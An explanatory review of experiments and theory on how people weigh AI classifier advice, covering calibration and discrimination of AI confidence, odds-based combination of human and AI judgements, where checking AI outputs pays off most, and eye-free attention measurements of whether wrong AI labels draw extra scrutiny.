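# How people weigh AI advice they are certain or uncertain about

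## What happens when a person takes advice from an AI classifier

An AI classifier is a computer program that sorts things into categories. It may label a photograph as genuine or AI-generated, a patch of skin as healthy or suspicious, or a statement as true or false. In many settings the label is only advice, and a person makes the final decision. In *Advice from artificial intelligence*, Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024) distinguish such advisory systems from AI that acts on its own, or that acts unless a human overseer overrides it. Experimenters have studied whether people give more attention and weight to the AI outputs they feel sure of or to those they doubt, and how accurately people estimate how often the AI is right.

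The experiments borrow from older research on advice between people. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes the "judge-advisor" procedure, in which a participant estimates something like the year the Suez Canal first opened, sees someone else's estimate and may then revise their own. Researchers later replaced the human adviser with an AI. The terms for relying on advice too much or too little come from engineering psychology. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" to mean over-reliance on automation and "disuse" to mean under-reliance.

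### One trial, step by step

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, ran a typical experiment with 131 participants, some in a laboratory and some online. In one of its two tasks, participants decided whether images of faces, objects, landscapes and animals were real photographs or AI-generated fakes. They judged 216 images alone in a first session. In a second session, on another day, they judged the same material again, but each image now came with a label, "Real" or "Fake", which the experimenters presented as an AI's classification. After each decision, participants rated how certain they were of it on a seven-point scale.

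Other experiments record people's judgements before and after the advice in a single trial. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, showed people a three-second animation of falling dots and asked which of four colours was the most common. Participants answered and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then saw the AI's answer, with a confidence rating on the same scale, and could change their own answer and rating. The correct answer appeared at the end of each trial. In *Algorithm, expert, or both?*, the advice appeared only when it contradicted the participant's first answer.

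Participants in these experiments now usually answer before they see the AI's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found this design in 20 of them; four showed the advice together with the item, and some did both. If a participant sees the label "Fake" straight away and answers "fake", they may have followed the label, or they might have given that answer without it. An earlier answer, from the same trial or a separate session, helps the experimenter tell which. Asking for one may also change the behaviour under study, because it makes people think about the item on their own, which a busy user with a label already on the screen might never do.

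### Why experimenters script the AI

Peters and Scharlau simulated the AI in their experiment by generating labels at random, each with a 90% probability of being correct. In the middle of the session they lowered that probability to 75%, then 60%, then 45%, before returning it to 90%. Unlike a real classifier, the simulation let them know which labels were wrong and control how many wrong labels a participant saw and when. With a very accurate real system, a participant might see only two or three errors in an hour, too few to show how people respond to them.

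Researchers have to judge how often the AI in a study should be wrong. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency trauma decisions with 35 clinicians, set the AI's accuracy at 75%. The researchers wanted enough wrong recommendations to reveal over-reliance, but not so many that the clinicians would stop trusting the system. They placed the errors on borderline treatments, where a mistake looks realistic. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) also uses a figure of 75%, but it includes partial credit. Of every eight suggestions, five pointed to the best target, two to a poorer one that earned half credit, and one to the worst. If only the best target counted as correct, the AI's accuracy would be 62.5%.

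Participants also have to believe that the advice comes from an AI, or at least imagine that it does. Peters and Scharlau told participants that a validation test had shown the model to be very good at the task, though not free of errors. They excluded computer science students from the laboratory sample because they would be harder to convince. In *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*, Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026) instead told participants that the labels did not come from an AI and asked them to imagine that they did. They argued that this matters little for visual attention but conceded that it certainly matters for self-reported trust.

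Scripted AI advice is less realistic than advice from a working system. *What's the Difference?* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted self-diagnosis, used fixed replies with the same content for everyone, whereas a real symptom checker responds to what the user enters. Peters and Scharlau used random draws, so the AI was no more likely to be wrong about one kind of image than another. Real classifiers often make more errors on some kinds of input, and regular users can learn which. Participants who face random errors have no such pattern to learn, so they may seem worse at spotting bad advice than they would be with a familiar tool. A scripted accuracy of 75% is also not evidence of how accurate real AI systems are. In Raees and Papangelis's set, seven experiments simulated the AI and 15 used a real one.

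### Sure of what?

"Certain" is ambiguous in such a trial because it can refer to at least three things. Self-confidence is how sure the person is of their own answer. Displayed confidence is the figure, label or phrase on the screen that shows the AI's confidence in one output. Judged certainty is how sure the person is that this output is correct.

A user might be sorting real faces from generated ones with an AI's help. The user guesses that a dark, grainy photograph is real, and then the AI labels it "Fake, 90% sure". The user remembers that the AI has been wrong on about four in ten photographs like it. Displayed confidence is 90%, judged certainty is perhaps 60% because the user has lowered the figure to account for the AI's record, and self-confidence is a little over 50%.

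Someone who goes by the displayed number accepts the label without looking again. Someone who goes by judged certainty may well accept it too, since 60% is still better than a guess, but has good reason to enlarge the photograph first. An experimenter who recorded only that the user felt "unsure" could not tell whether the user doubted the AI or their own eyesight.

Published experiments differ in whether they record participants' self-confidence, the confidence the AI displays, or participants' certainty that the AI is correct. In Peters and Scharlau's trials, participants rated their confidence in their own decision on a seven-point scale, which measures self-confidence, although in the second session the AI's label had already influenced them. Li and Steyvers collected self-confidence twice per trial and controlled the AI's displayed confidence, but did not ask participants how likely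 they thought the AI's answer was to be correct. Peters and colleagues came closer to measuring this at the end of their second experiment, when they asked participants whether they had focused more on images where they were certain that the AI's classification was correct or on images where they were uncertain.

The same participants then estimated, from 0 to 100%, how often the AI had been correct. This estimated accuracy is a belief about all the outputs together, and it can differ widely from judged certainty about any one of them. For example, a person may think the AI is right 90% of the time but be sure it is wrong when it labels a photograph of a hand with six fingers "Real". If a person were perfectly consistent, their judged certainty averaged over all the outputs would equal their estimated accuracy. Real people may not be consistent in this way, particularly when they estimate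 accuracy from memory at the end of a long session.

### Following an output and looking at it

Reliance means acting on the advice, and it can be observed in the person's final decision. Raees and Papangelis distinguish it from trust, which is an attitude, because a person can distrust a system and still have to rely on it. Over-reliance is following incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Researchers measure these in several ways, but the definitions depend only on the advice, the final decision and the correct answer.

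Over-reliance and under-reliance are judged in hindsight. A person who always follows an AI that is right 90% of the time will over-rely on it for about one label in ten, but always following it may still be the best policy if the person would do worse alone. Peters and colleagues doubt that perfect reliance is a sensible target in practice. Anyone who could accept every correct label and reject every wrong one would probably know enough to do without the AI.

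Attention, as distinct from reliance, is the perceptual processing, time and checking that a person gives to an output, whatever they decide afterwards. Peters and colleagues describe a doctor who sees a mammogram of a dense breast classified as "cancerous". The doctor knows that mammography works poorly for dense breasts, so they doubt the classification and may give the image more attention than an unproblematic one. If they study it for a minute and then reject the label, an eye tracker would record a lot of attention, but the decision would show no reliance. People also sometimes rely on a label after paying it little attention, as when it matches what they expected and they accept it after a glance.

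A long look is therefore weak evidence of either trust or distrust. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of eye-tracking research, likewise treats gaze separately from evaluation and behaviour. It also notes that in some tasks people with AI support searched less and checked more, so their total effort may hardly change even as it shifts from searching to checking.

### When a confidence figure is worth having

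The confidence an AI classifier displays can be judged on its calibration and its discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches how often the classifier is right. If it is well calibrated, 80% of the outputs marked 80% are correct. Discrimination is how well the confidence figures separate correct outputs from incorrect ones. Both measures also apply to people's confidence in their own answers.

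Three hypothetical AIs answer the same ten questions, each with four options. All three give the same answers, six of which are right, and they differ only in the confidence they display.

| Answer | Correct? | Flat AI | Graded AI | Inflated AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 60% | 80% | 99% |
| 2 | Yes | 60% | 80% | 99% |
| 3 | No | 60% | 40% | 90% |
| 4 | Yes | 60% | 40% | 99% |
| 5 | No | 60% | 80% | 90% |
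| 6 | Yes | 60% | 80% | 99% |
| 7 | No | 60% | 40% | 90% |
| 8 | Yes | 60% | 80% | 99% |
| 9 | No | 60% | 40% | 90% |
| 10 | Yes | 60% | 40% | 99% |

The flat AI is perfectly calibrated because it shows 60% every time and is right six times in ten, but its figures don't help a person pick out the four errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the same case to show that calibration does not imply discrimination. The graded AI is also calibrated (four of its five answers at 80% are right, and two of its five at 40%), and its figures give some information about which answers are right. The inflated AI is badly calibrated, with an average confidence of about 95% and an accuracy of 60%, but it discriminates perfectly because every answer at 99% is right and every answer at 90% is wrong.

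The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. For the graded AI, the right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in ten and lower confidence in two, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71. The flat AI scores 0.5 and the inflated AI scores 1.

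A person who has a 55% chance of answering each question correctly alone would get six in ten right by always following the flat AI. If they followed the graded AI when it reported 80% confidence and answered alone when it reported 40%, they would average 6.75 in ten. With the inflated AI they could reach 8.2, but only if they had worked out that its answers are wrong when it reports 90% confidence.

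Li and Steyvers found a similar pattern in real participants, who saw the correct answer after every trial, so they could learn what the figures meant. They held the AI's accuracy at 66% and varied its discrimination between groups. Final accuracy was 67% in the group whose AI had an AUROC of 0.5, and 78% in the group whose AI had an AUROC of 0.99. Another group also reached 78% with an AI that was right only 55% of the time but had an AUROC of 0.99.

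Actual AI systems often have poor calibration and poor discrimination. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that the models it tested were generally overconfident whether their answers were right or wrong, so answers marked "90% sure" may not be right 90% of the time. Developers can often fix calibration afterwards by rescaling the confidence figures. Discrimination is harder to fix and, according to Li and Steyvers, typically requires changes to the model or its training. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, gave 554 answers in an image task with an average confidence of 97% and an accuracy of 53%. Rescaling lowered its average confidence to 53%, but discrimination remained poor, with an AUROC of 0.64 before and 0.62 after. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity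 Across Diverse Tasks*, found that the confidence of another OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, was similar for right and wrong answers. On their three sets of deception-detection questions, its AUROC was about 0.5.

Yona and colleagues put the typical AUROC for language models on factual questions at 0.70 to 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that was wrong 25% of the time. Withholding enough low-confidence answers to cut its errors to 5% also meant discarding 52% of its correct answers. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports higher AUROCs, between 0.80 and 0.96, for narrower systems. One system in that audit made only six errors among 819 Portuguese answers at a confidence of 97% or more, but those six looked as safe as the 813 correct ones.

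## How much weight uncertain and confident advice deserves

Suppose a person is 60% sure that a photograph is real, and then an AI labels it "Fake, 90% sure". The person can work out exactly how sure to be now by multiplying the odds from the two judgements, if real and fake photographs are equally common, both confidence figures are calibrated, and the two judgements rest on independent evidence. Independence here means that, among real photographs, the AI's figure is unrelated to what the person thought, and the same holds among fakes.

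### Multiplying the odds

Odds are the chance of one answer divided by the chance of the other. The person's odds that the photograph is real are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The AI's are 10 to 90, or one ninth. Multiplying the two gives one sixth, or a probability of about 14% that the photograph is real, so the person should switch to "fake". If the AI had shown "Fake, 55% sure", its odds for "real" would have been 45 to 55, or 0.82. The product would have been 1.23 and the probability about 55%, so the person should stay with "real".

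If a person is 60% sure that a photograph is real and a calibrated AI labels it "Fake, 90% sure", the chance that it is real falls to about 14%. Among 1,000 photographs that the person is rightly 60% sure are real, 600 are real and 400 are fake. The AI gives that label to fakes nine times as often as to real photographs, for example to 45% of the fakes and 5% of the real ones. The label then appears on 180 fakes and 30 real photographs, so 30 of the 210 labeled photographs are real.

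*Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021) relies on the same independence assumption, and first rescales the classifier's probabilities to calibrate them. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* weights each person's vote by the logarithm of the odds implied by that person's confidence, and adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the odds. The weight is 2.20 at 90% confidence, 0.41 at 60% and 0.20 at 55%. Advice at 90% confidence therefore deserves about eleven times the weight of advice at 55%, and advice at 50% deserves none.

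When the person and the AI disagree in a two-way choice, the rule is to choose the answer of whichever is more confident. Li and Steyvers similarly derive that a person should switch to the AI's answer once its chance of being right exceeds their own. Someone who is guessing at random should follow any AI that does better than chance.

The calculation changes when real and fake photographs are not equally common. If four in five photographs were fakes, both confidence figures would already reflect that base rate, and multiplying them would count it twice. Dividing the product by the starting odds of 1 to 4 that a photograph is real removes the double count. The chance that the photograph is real then rises from 14% to 40%, so "fake" is still the more likely answer, but by a much smaller margin.

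### Why checking follows the opposite rule

If the base rates are again equal, the person who switches after the 90% advice has a 14% chance of being wrong, and the person who keeps their answer after the 55% advice has a 45% chance. A perfect check, perhaps tracing each photograph to the original camera file, would prevent about 14 errors per hundred photographs after the 90% advice and 45 after the 55% advice. Although confident advice deserves more weight in the decision, uncertain advice deserves more scrutiny because checking it prevents about three times as many errors.

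Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, give the general result for a classifier that passes some cases to human reviewers. If p is the calibrated probability of one answer, a perfect review adds the smaller of p and 1 − p to expected accuracy. This gain is largest when p is 0.5, so a team that can review only a fixed number of cases gains the most accuracy by reviewing those with p closest to 0.5.

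The value of checking AI advice depends on the probability a person reaches after combining the AI's stated confidence with their own view. A person who is 90% sure that a photograph is real and sees "Fake, 90% sure" ends up at 50%, where checking is most useful, even though the AI's confidence was high. If the person had instead been 60% sure that the photograph was fake, the same label would have taken them to 93%, and a perfect check would raise their chance of being right by only seven percentage points.

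### The argument for scrutiny, premise by premise

The argument for concentrating on uncertain outputs is that people don't have time to check everything, and that a check is worth the chance that it corrects an error, which is highest near even odds. By this reasoning, people should use their checking time on the outputs they are least sure of.

Deeper checks take more effort. In the mathematical model of *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a quick look catches obvious errors, while subtler ones require recalculation, outside sources or an expert. A perfect check is worthwhile if the chance of an error times the loss it would cause exceeds the effort of checking. If a wrong answer means ten minutes of rework and a check takes two minutes, checking prevents an average of 4.5 minutes of rework after the 55% advice but only 1.4 after the 90% advice, so only the 55% advice is worth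 checking. If a wrong answer means an hour of rework, both are worth checking. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), which tested language models in the decision-maker's role, six of the seven models ran a check that cost 0.30 units and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046.

Targeting human checks may greatly reduce the number needed, or barely reduce it. In *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026) compared targeted checks with evenly spread ones. Their method reached the same precision with up to 22.7% fewer human labels in one comparison, but only 4.5% fewer in another. They were estimating quantities across many items, so an error on one item mattered less than it would to someone deciding a single case.

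The second premise needs some refinement, because a check has value only if it could change the decision. Suppose the check is an independent second opinion that is right 80% of the time. After the 90% advice, a second opinion of "real" would raise the chance of "real" only from 14% to 40%, so the person would still answer "fake" and the check would have no value. After the 55% advice, they would follow the second opinion either way, and their expected accuracy would rise from 55% to 80%. The benefit of an imperfect check can therefore be much more than three times as large for uncertain outputs as for confident ones.

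Some errors are also worse than others, which means a check is not always most useful at even odds. If missing a tumour is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should act once the chance of a tumour exceeds one in eleven, and a check is most useful at exactly that point. The scan most worth rechecking is then one labelled "healthy, 91% sure". Muric and Minton note a similar shift when the goal is a high F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation* (2026), which is about using risk scores to allocate limited resources, also finds that the gains from screening grow with the uncertainty near the cutoff, but depend on good risk estimates.

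The third premise follows from arithmetic if the person's combined probability is calibrated and all errors are equally bad. The serious objections concern cases where that probability isn't calibrated or where looking harder doesn't help.

### Confident errors and hopeless cases

Even a calibrated AI can make many confident errors. If it gives 900 outputs at 95% confidence and 100 at 55%, it will make about 45 errors in each group. Someone who checks only the uncertain outputs will miss about half of the errors. This is still a good use of their time, because 100 checks find about 45 errors among the uncertain outputs and about five among the confident ones.

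The objection is stronger when the AI's confidence does little to distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones, because using it to choose which outputs to check may then be little better than choosing at random. A person who never checks confident outputs also has little chance of discovering this problem. Checking a few of them at random can help reveal it, as well as correct errors. Ye and colleagues build the same idea into their method, which uses each human label both to improve the current estimate and to determine where further labels would help most.

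Confident advice can also stop people from making useful checks. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) analyses a perfectly rational person who receives AI advice and then decides how much effort to put into gathering more information. If there are only two possible states, such as real and fake, advice never lowers the expected quality of the final decision, even if the person checks less, but with three states it can. In the paper's example, a treatment greatly helps patients with a severe condition, slightly helps low-risk patients and harms a group for whom it is unsuitable. Advice can make the doctor sure enough to skip useful tests that they would otherwise have run. The result covers only the quality of the decision, not the effort saved by checking less.

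Some uncertain items, however, can't be settled by checking. A photograph may be so blurred that ten more minutes of study reveal nothing. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* multiplies the AI's chance of error by the chance that a check of a given depth detects the error, and the same calculation works here. If the AI has a 45% chance of error on blurred photographs and the person would spot only one in five of those errors, checking corrects the answer on 9% of the photographs. If the AI has a 14% chance of error on sharp photographs and the person would spot four in five, checking corrects about 11%, so the confident answers are slightly better to check. Uncertainty is a good guide to what to check only among items that the person could settle by looking.

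### Evidence shared with the AI

Multiplying odds also goes wrong when the person and the AI rely on the same evidence. If both are 75% sure that a portrait is fake, multiplication gives 90%. But if both are reacting only to the same misshapen ear, that evidence should count once, and the right figure is still 75%. A person who multiplies thinks the chance of error is 10% when it is 25%, and so checks too little.

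*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who makes this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect. Overlap is the share of the AI's information that is redundant given what the person already knows. When overlap is low, the advice helps despite the mistake. When it is intermediate, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and only a capable enough AI improves them. When it is high, either the person alone or the AI alone does better than the person with advice. Better AI may not reduce the overlap, which stays roughly constant in the model if the AI draws on a fixed pool of sources.

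How much human and AI errors overlap depends on the task. Xu and colleagues found almost no overlap on the Hidden Agenda dataset, although cases in which people could correct the AI were relatively rare across their study. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* accounts for this overlap by estimating the correlation between the human and the AI from past cases, but an individual user seldom has a record of such cases.

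### Why calibration alone may not be enough

Dependence between the person's and the AI's judgments can do more harm than double counting. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any fixed rule for turning calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer does worse than the least accurate party alone in some situations, unless the rule essentially always defers to the same party.

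| Number of photographs | Person's probability of "fake" | AI's probability of "fake" | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 90% | 90% | Fake |
| 3 | 90% | 40% | Real |
| 3 | 40% | 90% | Real |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | Fake |

The person is perfectly calibrated. Of the 30 photographs they rate 90% likely to be fake, 27 are fake, and of the five they rate 40% likely to be fake, two are. The AI is also perfectly calibrated, and each gets 30 of the 35 right alone. Multiplying their odds together gets only 27 right, because when they disagree, the combined odds always favor the more confident answer, which here is always wrong.

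Complete certainty is the one safe exception in Peng and colleagues' theorem. A calibrated party that gives a probability of 100% is always right, whatever the other believes, but a probability of 95% may not be accurate when the other party disagrees. To do better reliably, the person needs independent evidence or knowledge of how the two parties' judgements are related.

In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) assumed that a rational person follows a monotone rule, under which a rise in their own confidence in "fake", or in the AI's, never makes them less willing to answer "fake". They proved that in infinitely many situations every monotone rule performs worse than the best possible rule, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is informative.

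The 35 photographs are such a situation. A perfect score requires answering "fake" when both probabilities are 40% and "real" when one of them rises to 90%, which hardly anyone would think to do. The best monotone rule answers "fake" only when both are at 90%, and gets 33 right. The difficulty arises because the AI is calibrated on average across all levels of the person's confidence, but not necessarily at any one level.

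Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez therefore propose aligning the AI's confidence with the person's. Suppose that both are at least as confident in "fake" for photographs in group A as for those in group B. Under perfect alignment, fakes must be at least as common in group A as in group B. Some monotone rule is then optimal, and if alignment is nearly perfect, some monotone rule is nearly optimal. Developers can achieve alignment by recalibrating the AI's figures separately for each level of the person's confidence. For the photographs in the table, the recalibrated AI would always show 0% or 100% and be right. The person would have to enter their confidence before the software displayed the AI's.

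The first empirical support came from existing data on 15,063 predictions by 471 people across four tasks. Alignment was best in a task about recognising American cities from images, which was also the only task where people with advice outperformed the AI alone. But the tasks differed in many other ways, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez urged caution.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) describes an experiment with 703 participants. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile was red or black. They then saw a calibrated AI's confidence and could revise their guess. The experimenters varied alignment by biasing which cards participants saw. Among participants whose first guess was not the best one, those in the better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to end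 on the best guess. But these groups had also seen different cards. A cleaner comparison kept the same selection of cards and recalibrated the AI's confidence, which cut the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12 but improved final guesses by only about two percentage points.

Alignment might matter more over time. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, studied how quickly a decision-maker can learn the best rule from feedback. With four levels of self-confidence and 13 possible AI figures, the learner faces 52 combinations. Under perfect alignment, the learner needs only four cut-offs, one for each level of self-confidence. On data from the card game and the four earlier tasks, algorithms that used this shortcut learned faster than one that didn't, except in a task about predicting income, where alignment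 was poor. Because all the learners in these tests were algorithms, it is still unknown whether people would benefit as much.

### Scoring people against a rational user

These rules also suggest a fairer way to judge reliance than by hindsight. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. They define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own, and over-reliance as doing so more often than the rational decision-maker would.

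Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 questions, each with two possible answers. On 50 of them the AI has a 90% chance of being right, and on the other 50 the person has a 70% chance. Always following the AI gives 60 correct answers on average, and never following it gives 40. The higher score, 60, is the rational baseline. Choosing the answer more likely to be right each time gives 80 on average, which is the rational benchmark.

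Now suppose a person follows the AI 70 times: in 40 of the cases that favour the AI and 30 of those that favour the person. They average 60 correct answers, 20 below the benchmark of 80. A rational decision-maker who also had to follow the AI 70 times would pick the best 70 cases and average 72. The eight answers between 80 and 72 are the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often, and the 12 between 72 and 60 are the discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between baseline and benchmark, here 20, which gives 0.4 and 0.6.

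Separating how often people follow AI advice from which advice they follow changed the interpretation of earlier experiments. In one, people answered law-school admission questions with AI help and followed the AI more often than was ideal. This hurt their performance very little. Nearly all of their loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust it less would have done little good. In another, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this than they were that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from combining its answers with theirs.

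Guo and colleagues calculated the benchmarks from the same responses they were evaluating, which tends to set the standard too high, but a more conservative method supported their conclusions. The framework scores only the choice between the person's answer and the AI's, so spending an hour checking the wrong outputs would not lower someone's score unless their final answers got worse.

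## Whether people attend more to AI outputs they are sure or unsure of

People with limited time to check AI outputs usually gain most by checking the ones they are least sure of. In one large fact-checking experiment, people did spend more time on statements when the AI was uncertain than when it was confident. But in laboratory measurements of visual attention, Peters and colleagues found that wrong labels drew no more attention than correct ones, and that images that were easy to classify drew more attention than difficult ones.

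Peters and colleagues measured attention because a person's final decision doesn't reveal whether they noticed an error. They cite a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan in which participants trusted correct advice more than incorrect advice, but also trusted advice more when it came with a randomly generated heat map as its explanation. Participants who followed wrong advice may have missed the error, or they may have seen it and followed the advice anyway. Asking them would reveal errors they had clearly recognised, but perhaps not a vague sense that something was wrong. Peters and colleagues hoped that this useful suspicion, which they call healthy distrust, would appear as a change in attention.

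### Measuring attention with two flickering images

In each trial, two line figures appeared, one on each side of the screen. Each figure briefly disappeared and came back, and the participant said which had flickered first. The flickers were simultaneous in some trials and 17, 50 or 100 milliseconds apart in the others. Attention speeds up perception, so a person attending more to the left figure tends to see its flicker first, even when the two are simultaneous.

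The analysis uses Bundesen's 1990 theory of visual attention, which treats perception as a race. A person has a fixed attentional capacity, C, and divides it among the things in view. The share that goes to one figure is its attentional weight, w. With two figures in view, the person processes one at a rate of C × w and the other at C × (1 − w). The flicker that the person finishes processing first enters visual short-term memory first, so it seems to have happened first.

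If a figure with weight w flickers t seconds before the other one, the probability that the person correctly names it as the first is:

P = 1 − (1 − w) × e^(−C × w × t)

The exponential term is the chance that the person has not finished processing the first flicker when the second begins. If so, the person finishes processing the second flicker before the first with probability 1 − w.

If C is 100 hertz, a person can process 100 flickers a second. If they also divide their attention evenly, they would give the right answer 78% of the time at a delay of 17 milliseconds and 96% of the time at 50 milliseconds. When both figures flicker together, t is zero and the formula reduces to w, so someone who gives 60% of their attention to the left figure would name it as the first 60% of the time. Across many trials, greater accuracy points to a larger C, and a bias towards one figure points to a larger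 w for that figure.

The method works with almost any pair of images, and it can detect shifts of attention that happen without eye movement. But it measures attention over only a fraction of a second, whereas checking an AI's answer can take minutes.

### Easy figures drew more attention than hard ones

The first experiment had no AI labels. Thirty-two students learned to sort abstract figures into two types, A and B. They could classify a blue figure by the shape of its one curved line. They had to judge whether a red figure was wider than it was tall, which is hard when the two are nearly equal. In a quarter of the trials, they had two seconds to classify the figures after judging the flicker.

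When a harder red figure appeared beside an easier blue one, participants gave the red figure only 45% of their attention (95% interval 44% to 47%). Peters and colleagues had expected the harder figures to attract more attention. Capacity was about the same for every pairing.

The time limit may explain this result. Participants had two seconds to classify two figures and could win a €20 bonus for being among the best performers, so it may have made sense to give the easy answer first. A user who has to act on AI advice within seconds might do the same, but one with ten minutes has less reason to favour easy cases. Peters and colleagues accept that the preference might disappear or reverse without the time limit.

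Colour may also explain the effect, since the blue lines contrasted more with the grey background than the red lines did and so may have been easier to notice. Peters and colleagues doubt that this accounts for the whole effect, because the lines were thin and the difference in contrast was modest.

Peters and colleagues' results for pairs of red figures give more reason to suspect that colour affected attention. In these pairs, one figure had proportions that were harder to judge. Participants classified 57% of the harder red figures correctly and 68% of the easier ones, a wider gap than the one between red figures (63%) and blue figures (69%) overall. Yet this difference in difficulty did not shift attention, as the harder figure received a weight of 0.51 (interval 0.49 to 0.53).

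Certainty could still explain the preference for easier figures. Participants could tell at a glance that a blue figure would be easy, but they had to start comparing height and width to find out that a particular red figure was hard. They may have favoured figures they expected to be able to judge, with colour as the only quick clue. An experiment with the colours swapped would help to separate these explanations. The second experiment again showed a preference for easier figures, with a weight of 0.52 against 0.48 for harder ones, but that analysis also did not separate differences in colour from differences in proportions.

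### Wrong labels drew no extra attention

Fifty-one students took part in the second experiment, and Peters and colleagues excluded two whose flicker judgements were no better than guesses. Students had to classify at least 80% of the figures correctly in a practice block before they could start the main task. A letter in the centre of the screen, A or B, now gave the supposed AI's label for both figures. The label was right for both figures in a third of the trials, wrong for both in another third, and right for only one in the rest. After each flicker judgement, students had three seconds per figure to decide whether the label was correct.

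Peters and colleagues predicted that in trials with one correct and one incorrect classification, the wrongly labelled figure would receive more than half of the attention. It received a weight of 0.50, with an interval of 0.49 to 0.51. The narrow interval suggests that any average pull towards wrong labels in this task was very small.

Capacity averaged 112 hertz when both figures had correct labels, 106 when both had wrong ones and 107 when one was correct and one wrong. The 6-hertz difference between the first two conditions has an interval of −2.1 to 14, so it could be zero. Peters and colleagues treated differences below 5 hertz as negligible and found that the true difference was only about one and a half times as likely to be above that threshold as below it, which they call weak support. According to the equation, a drop from 112 to 106 hertz would lower accuracy at the 17-millisecond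 delay from about 80% to 79%.

The meaning of a drop in capacity is also unclear. Peters and colleagues predicted a difference but not its direction. Higher capacity might indicate greater alertness, while lower capacity might indicate that a mismatch between figure and label takes up mental resources. Participants whose capacity fell more when the labels were wrong were no better or worse at judging whether labels were correct (the correlation was 0.04).

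Participants can be certain that a label is wrong, or unsure about one that is correct. Someone who sees at once that a figure labelled A belongs to type B, for example, has little reason to keep looking. The comparison between correct and wrong labels therefore tests whether errors attract attention, and only indirectly whether doubt does. The comparison between easy and hard figures tests the effect of doubt more directly, but it has the problem with colour.

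The task also gave participants no reason to be selective about which labels they checked. They had to judge every label, and half of the labels were wrong, so they couldn't safely skip any. Ordinary users of a reliable AI, who don't have to check its labels, could accept most of them at a glance and save their effort for the doubtful ones.

In a quarter of the trials, participants could answer "show again later" to return to a difficult case instead of judging the label immediately. Only 12 participants used this option, on average about ten times out of 420 opportunities. Participants had little incentive to use it, and Peters and colleagues draw no conclusion from it.

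### What participants said they had focused on

At the end of the experiment, participants rated on a five-point scale whether they had focused more on labels they were certain were correct or on labels they were uncertain about. Peters and colleagues then sorted them into "sure", "unsure" and undecided groups.

The flicker results barely support these self-reports. If people in the unsure group had attended more to suspicious labels, they should have given wrongly labelled figures more weight. Their average weight for those figures was 0.51, compared with 0.50 in both other groups. Peters and colleagues describe this as a slight tendency at most.

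The groups differed more in overall capacity. Averaged across all label conditions, the sure group's capacity was 22 hertz lower than the undecided group's (interval: 2.1 to 41 hertz lower). The unsure group's capacity was 9.7 hertz higher than the undecided group's, but the interval ran from 13 hertz lower to 33 hertz higher, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

C measures how fast someone processes both flickers together, not which figure they favoured, so it does not establish that people who concentrate on doubtful outputs are more attentive. Someone with a high capacity could use most of it on labels they were sure of. The direction of cause is also uncertain. Peters and colleagues suggest that participants who struggled with the flicker task may have had enough attention only for the figures they were sure about, while those who found it easy could also consider the others.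 Motivation might also explain both a high capacity and a report of having worked on the doubtful cases.

Peters and colleagues did not include the comparison between groups in the plan they registered before the experiment. They made it after looking for an explanation of differences between individuals, so the pattern needs to be confirmed in a new sample. High capacity estimates are also imprecise because they rest on very few mistakes. At a delay of 100 milliseconds, someone with a capacity of 100 hertz would be wrong less than once in a hundred trials, so a single slip of the finger can change the estimate considerably.

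The article does not report how many participants were in each group, so we can't tell whether more people said they focused on labels they were sure of or on labels they doubted. The question also offered no accurate answer for someone who had focused on obviously wrong labels, since they were neither certain that those labels were correct nor uncertain about them. Participants were also summarising 840 trials from memory, and their focus may have changed during those trials.

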